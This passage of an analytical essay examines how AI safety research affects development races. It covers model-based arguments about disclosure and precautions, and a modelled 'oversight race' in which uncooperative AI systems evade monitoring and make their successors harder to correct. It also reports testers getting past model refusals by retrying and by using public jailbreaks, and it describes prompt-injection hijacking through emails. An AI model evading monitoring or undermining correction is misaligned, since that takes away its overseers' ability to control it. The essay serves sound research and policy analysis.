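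The first condition doesn't depend on the lag, so a disclosure that helps only distant followers doesn't affect whether the leader can control its own system. A disclosure that speeds up the leader by a month must bring control methods forward by more than a month to improve the leader's chances of control, and it also leaves a month less to build defences.

### Whether safeguards spread too

A developer that later builds the same system has to adopt the same control methods by the time it does. Tests of open-weight models suggest that safeguards, at least those against misuse, spread less well than capabilities.

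When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer security, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer security, even when testers used a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

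In this comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' additional filters switched on. Nobody can impose such filters on a downloaded model, so part of the difference comes from releasing the weights, and the comparison doesn't show that Z.ai knows less about safeguards. Users can also remove GLM-5.2's refusals.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads for its user. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI's tailored attacks were less effective against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but more effective than against American closed models.

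Developers have a commercial reason to make their systems resist hijacking, which protects customers, but much less reason to add refusals, which stop customers from getting what they asked for. Control methods probably fall in between, since no developer wants to lose control of its own system but some may not want to pay for the precautions. The safety methods that spread most easily, such as human feedback, may also add the most to capabilities.

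### Precautions that only careful developers take

One argument against doing safety research without regulation is that it makes a reckless developer more likely to be the one who builds a dangerous system. According to this argument, if no law requires a new precaution, careful laboratories adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. The reckless laboratories then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research.

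Suppose a careful laboratory and a reckless one are equally likely to be the first to build an advanced AI system. The chance of disaster is 10% if the careful laboratory is first and 40% if the reckless one is. Researchers then find a precaution that halves the risk for any laboratory that uses it.

| Who takes the precaution | Chance that the careful laboratory is first | Overall chance of disaster |
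|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 25% |
| The careful one, at a small cost in speed | 45% | about 24% |
| The careful one, at a large cost in speed | 30% | about 30% |
| Both, because the law requires it | 50% | 12.5% |

The precaution does harm if it lowers the careful laboratory's chance of being first below about 43%. The argument is therefore valid, but its weakest premise is that precautions greatly reduce that chance, since laboratories with quite different attitudes to safety have so far had models of similar ability. Even if the premise is true, it supports regulation and less burdensome precautions more than it supports abandoning safety research, because regulators need research to know what to require.

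### Precautions that encourage risk

Safety research can also increase danger by making a system safe enough that a developer decides to build it. A company that would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster may accept more risk than the public would. Suppose it will build a system only if the chance of disaster is below 5%. If the chance is 20%, the company waits. If research cuts the chance to 4%, the company builds the system, and the research has raised the actual risk from zero to 4%. Further research that cut the chance to 1% would remove most of that increase.

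The example assumes that the company would otherwise have waited indefinitely. If fear of a rival would have made it go ahead next year at a 15% risk, cutting the risk to 4% is a clear improvement. So whether a partial safety result helps depends on what developers would have done without it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same effect in a formal model of two states racing to use a risky technology. If the states are holding back from using the most dangerous versions, making those versions safer also makes the states more willing to use them, so the total risk falls by less than expected and can even rise.

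They also found that the shared risk sometimes falls when the state that is behind catches up. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Count a disaster that harms both states as a loss of 1, and defeat by the rival as a smaller loss, e, which is larger the more hostile the two states are. The state that is behind will lose unless it gambles on a system it doesn't fully understand. The gamble has a 50% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of losing anyway:

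Expected loss from gambling = 0.2 + 0.3 × e

Expected loss from holding back = e

Gambling is the better choice if e is above about 0.29, so a state with an e of 0.2 holds back and one with an e of 0.6 gambles. If the second state were so far behind that the gamble had only a 10% chance of winning, it would hold back too, because e would have to exceed 0.67. But if the second state learned enough to gamble more safely, with the same 50% chance of winning, the shared risk of disaster would fall from 20% to 5%.

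A leak to a hostile rival can therefore make a race safer if the rival is already close enough to gamble, but the same leak to a distant rival might help it just enough to make gambling worthwhile. Neither calculation includes the risk that smaller groups get the technology from the rival and misuse it.

### What rivals know about one another

News about a rival's progress can change how much risk a developer takes, even if no technical knowledge comes with it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins:

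Score = capability − s

The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Again, e is how bad defeat is compared with disaster. Each team lowers its safety until a better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the result is:

Chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

The chance is zero if μ is at least e × n. Armstrong and his co-authors also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with μ set at 1.5.

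| Teams | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Teams cut safety to stay ahead when they know a rival is close, and to have any chance of winning when they know they are weak. Openness about progress is slightly safer than each team knowing only its own capability when e is 0.5, and slightly more dangerous when e is 1. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, so proliferation can increase the risk of losing control as well as the risk of misuse.

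These results don't support secrecy about safety methods, because the model only covers knowledge of who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries as one way to make rivals less hostile, and less hostility lowers the risk in every version of the model. Keeping teams ignorant of one another's progress would also be hard once they sell products.

### If AI does the research

AI systems that can do research could quickly change the ratio of safety to capability research. In the easier case from earlier, the world needs 100 more units of safety research and is 200 units of capability research away from dangerous AI. At 5 units of safety research and 10 units of capability research a year, it would reach both totals in year twenty. Now suppose AI makes one kind of research ten times faster two years before it does the same for the other.

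| | Capability research speeds up first | Safety research speeds up first |
|---|---|---|
| Current ratio during the two years | 0.05 | 5 |
| Safety research completed | 10 of 100 units | 100 of 100 units |
| Capability research completed | 200 of 200 units | 20 of 200 units |

In the first case, dangerous AI becomes possible when only a tenth of the safety research is done. In the second, the safety research is finished before most of the capability research has been done.

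*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts the first case. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as task length, the need for insight and the quality of feedback. Higher ratings mean that AI could speed up the work more easily. The ratings combine the author's judgement with answers from three AI systems. Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

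Nearly all of the gap between the capability and safety scores comes from feedback. A researcher who makes training cheaper can measure the saving, but an alignment theorist may not know whether an idea is any good. Without feedback, and with the other weights unchanged, capability research scores 6.02 and safety research 5.94. However, one area of capability research, better methods for a model's initial training, scores lower than three of the five safety areas because testing those methods takes so much compute.

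A commenter argued that feedback on capabilities will get worse as AI improves. To find out whether a model can do a week-long project, researchers have to wait a week or find a quicker substitute. Many safety problems might still break down into tasks that take minutes or hours. This difference could narrow the gap between safety and capabilities research, but the argument applies less to research on making models cheaper, where the result is easy to measure.

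In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is encouraging, and it fits the forecast's emphasis on feedback, because researchers can test a fix against a known failure. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure. The result would also raise the current ratio only if similar systems sped up capability research less than safety research.

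Developers can influence which kind of research speeds up first. The forecast suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times faster, that month would produce as much safety research as ten ordinary months. The forecast also recommends building tools to automate safety research, though it accepts that they might also help automate capability research. The same test applies to these tools as to any other safety project that leaks capability knowledge.

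### The oversight race

Automated researchers might also be uncooperative. In 2026, the research collective EleutherAI published a model of AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors. In the model, some of this work is uncooperative, meaning that it makes later systems harder to oversee or correct. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident. EleutherAI calls this leakage, which is unrelated to knowledge reaching outsiders.

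Developers detect some of the misbehaviour and fix some of what they detect. The core of the model is:

New uncooperative work = (1 − share fixed) × (accidental production + uncooperative work reproducing itself)

| Assumption | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share of AI work today | 5% | Developers observe about 2.5% and probably miss half |
| Share of misbehaviour that developers detect | 50% | Weak evidence from monitoring experiments and computer security |
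| Accidental production | 6.2% of cooperative work | Chosen to match today's share |
| Time to halve a known kind of misbehaviour | 4 months | Anthropic's tests of successive models |
| Time for AI work to double | 5 months | Trends in revenue, compute and algorithms |
| Skill and effort at evasion compared with monitoring | 2 to 1 | Judgement |

EleutherAI estimates that AI speeds up human developers by about 20%, so people still do about five-sixths of the work and uncooperative AI has little influence. Its influence grows once AI does nearly all the work. If 5 of every 100 units of AI work are uncooperative, the other 95 accidentally produce 5.9 uncooperative units and the 5 produce 5, for a total of 10.9. Developers fix 28% of these, which leaves 7.8. The uncooperative share has risen from 5% to about 8%, and it will keep rising.

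If developers kept fixing 28%, the share would level off at about 16%. In EleutherAI's central run it reaches about 25%, because uncooperative systems also work on evading detection and fewer cooperative systems are left to improve the monitoring.

EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, and the model's central run passes that point about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do. Nothing abrupt happens on either date, which challenges the 2015 picture of safety research as a fixed amount of work with a deadline. In this model, developers have to keep improving their oversight for as long as AI keeps growing.

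Tripling the effort on monitoring would keep the share below 10%, and so would fixing known problems six times as fast. Monitoring is the better use of effort, because even extremely fast repairs can't get the share below about 8% if developers don't find the problems they don't yet know about. Much more effort would be necessary if accidents were common. EleutherAI also tried a value of 90% for accidental production, to represent the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a new system suddenly turns against its developers. Monitoring and repair then both had to improve thirtyfold to keep the share to slightly over 10%.

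The observed rate of misbehaviour would give developers some warning. Of the runs that EleutherAI sampled, 35% ended well. Among runs where the observed rate was no higher than today's when AI reached human level, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. But for every good run there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's, so a low observed rate can't prove that developers are in control.

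One of the model's predictions is that newer tests will find misbehaviour that older tests missed in the same systems. This already has some support, since Anthropic's published scores for its older models have tended to get worse with each new version of the test. The trend suggests that developers miss some misbehaviour, but it doesn't suggest that the uncooperative share will reach 25%.

That figure depends heavily on assuming that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which EleutherAI accepts is not true today. If only a tenth did, the share would settle at around 1.5%. EleutherAI also assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that an AI system as good as people at building AI is also as good at building monitoring tools. If safety research is harder to automate because its results are harder to check, monitoring will improve more slowly than in the model.
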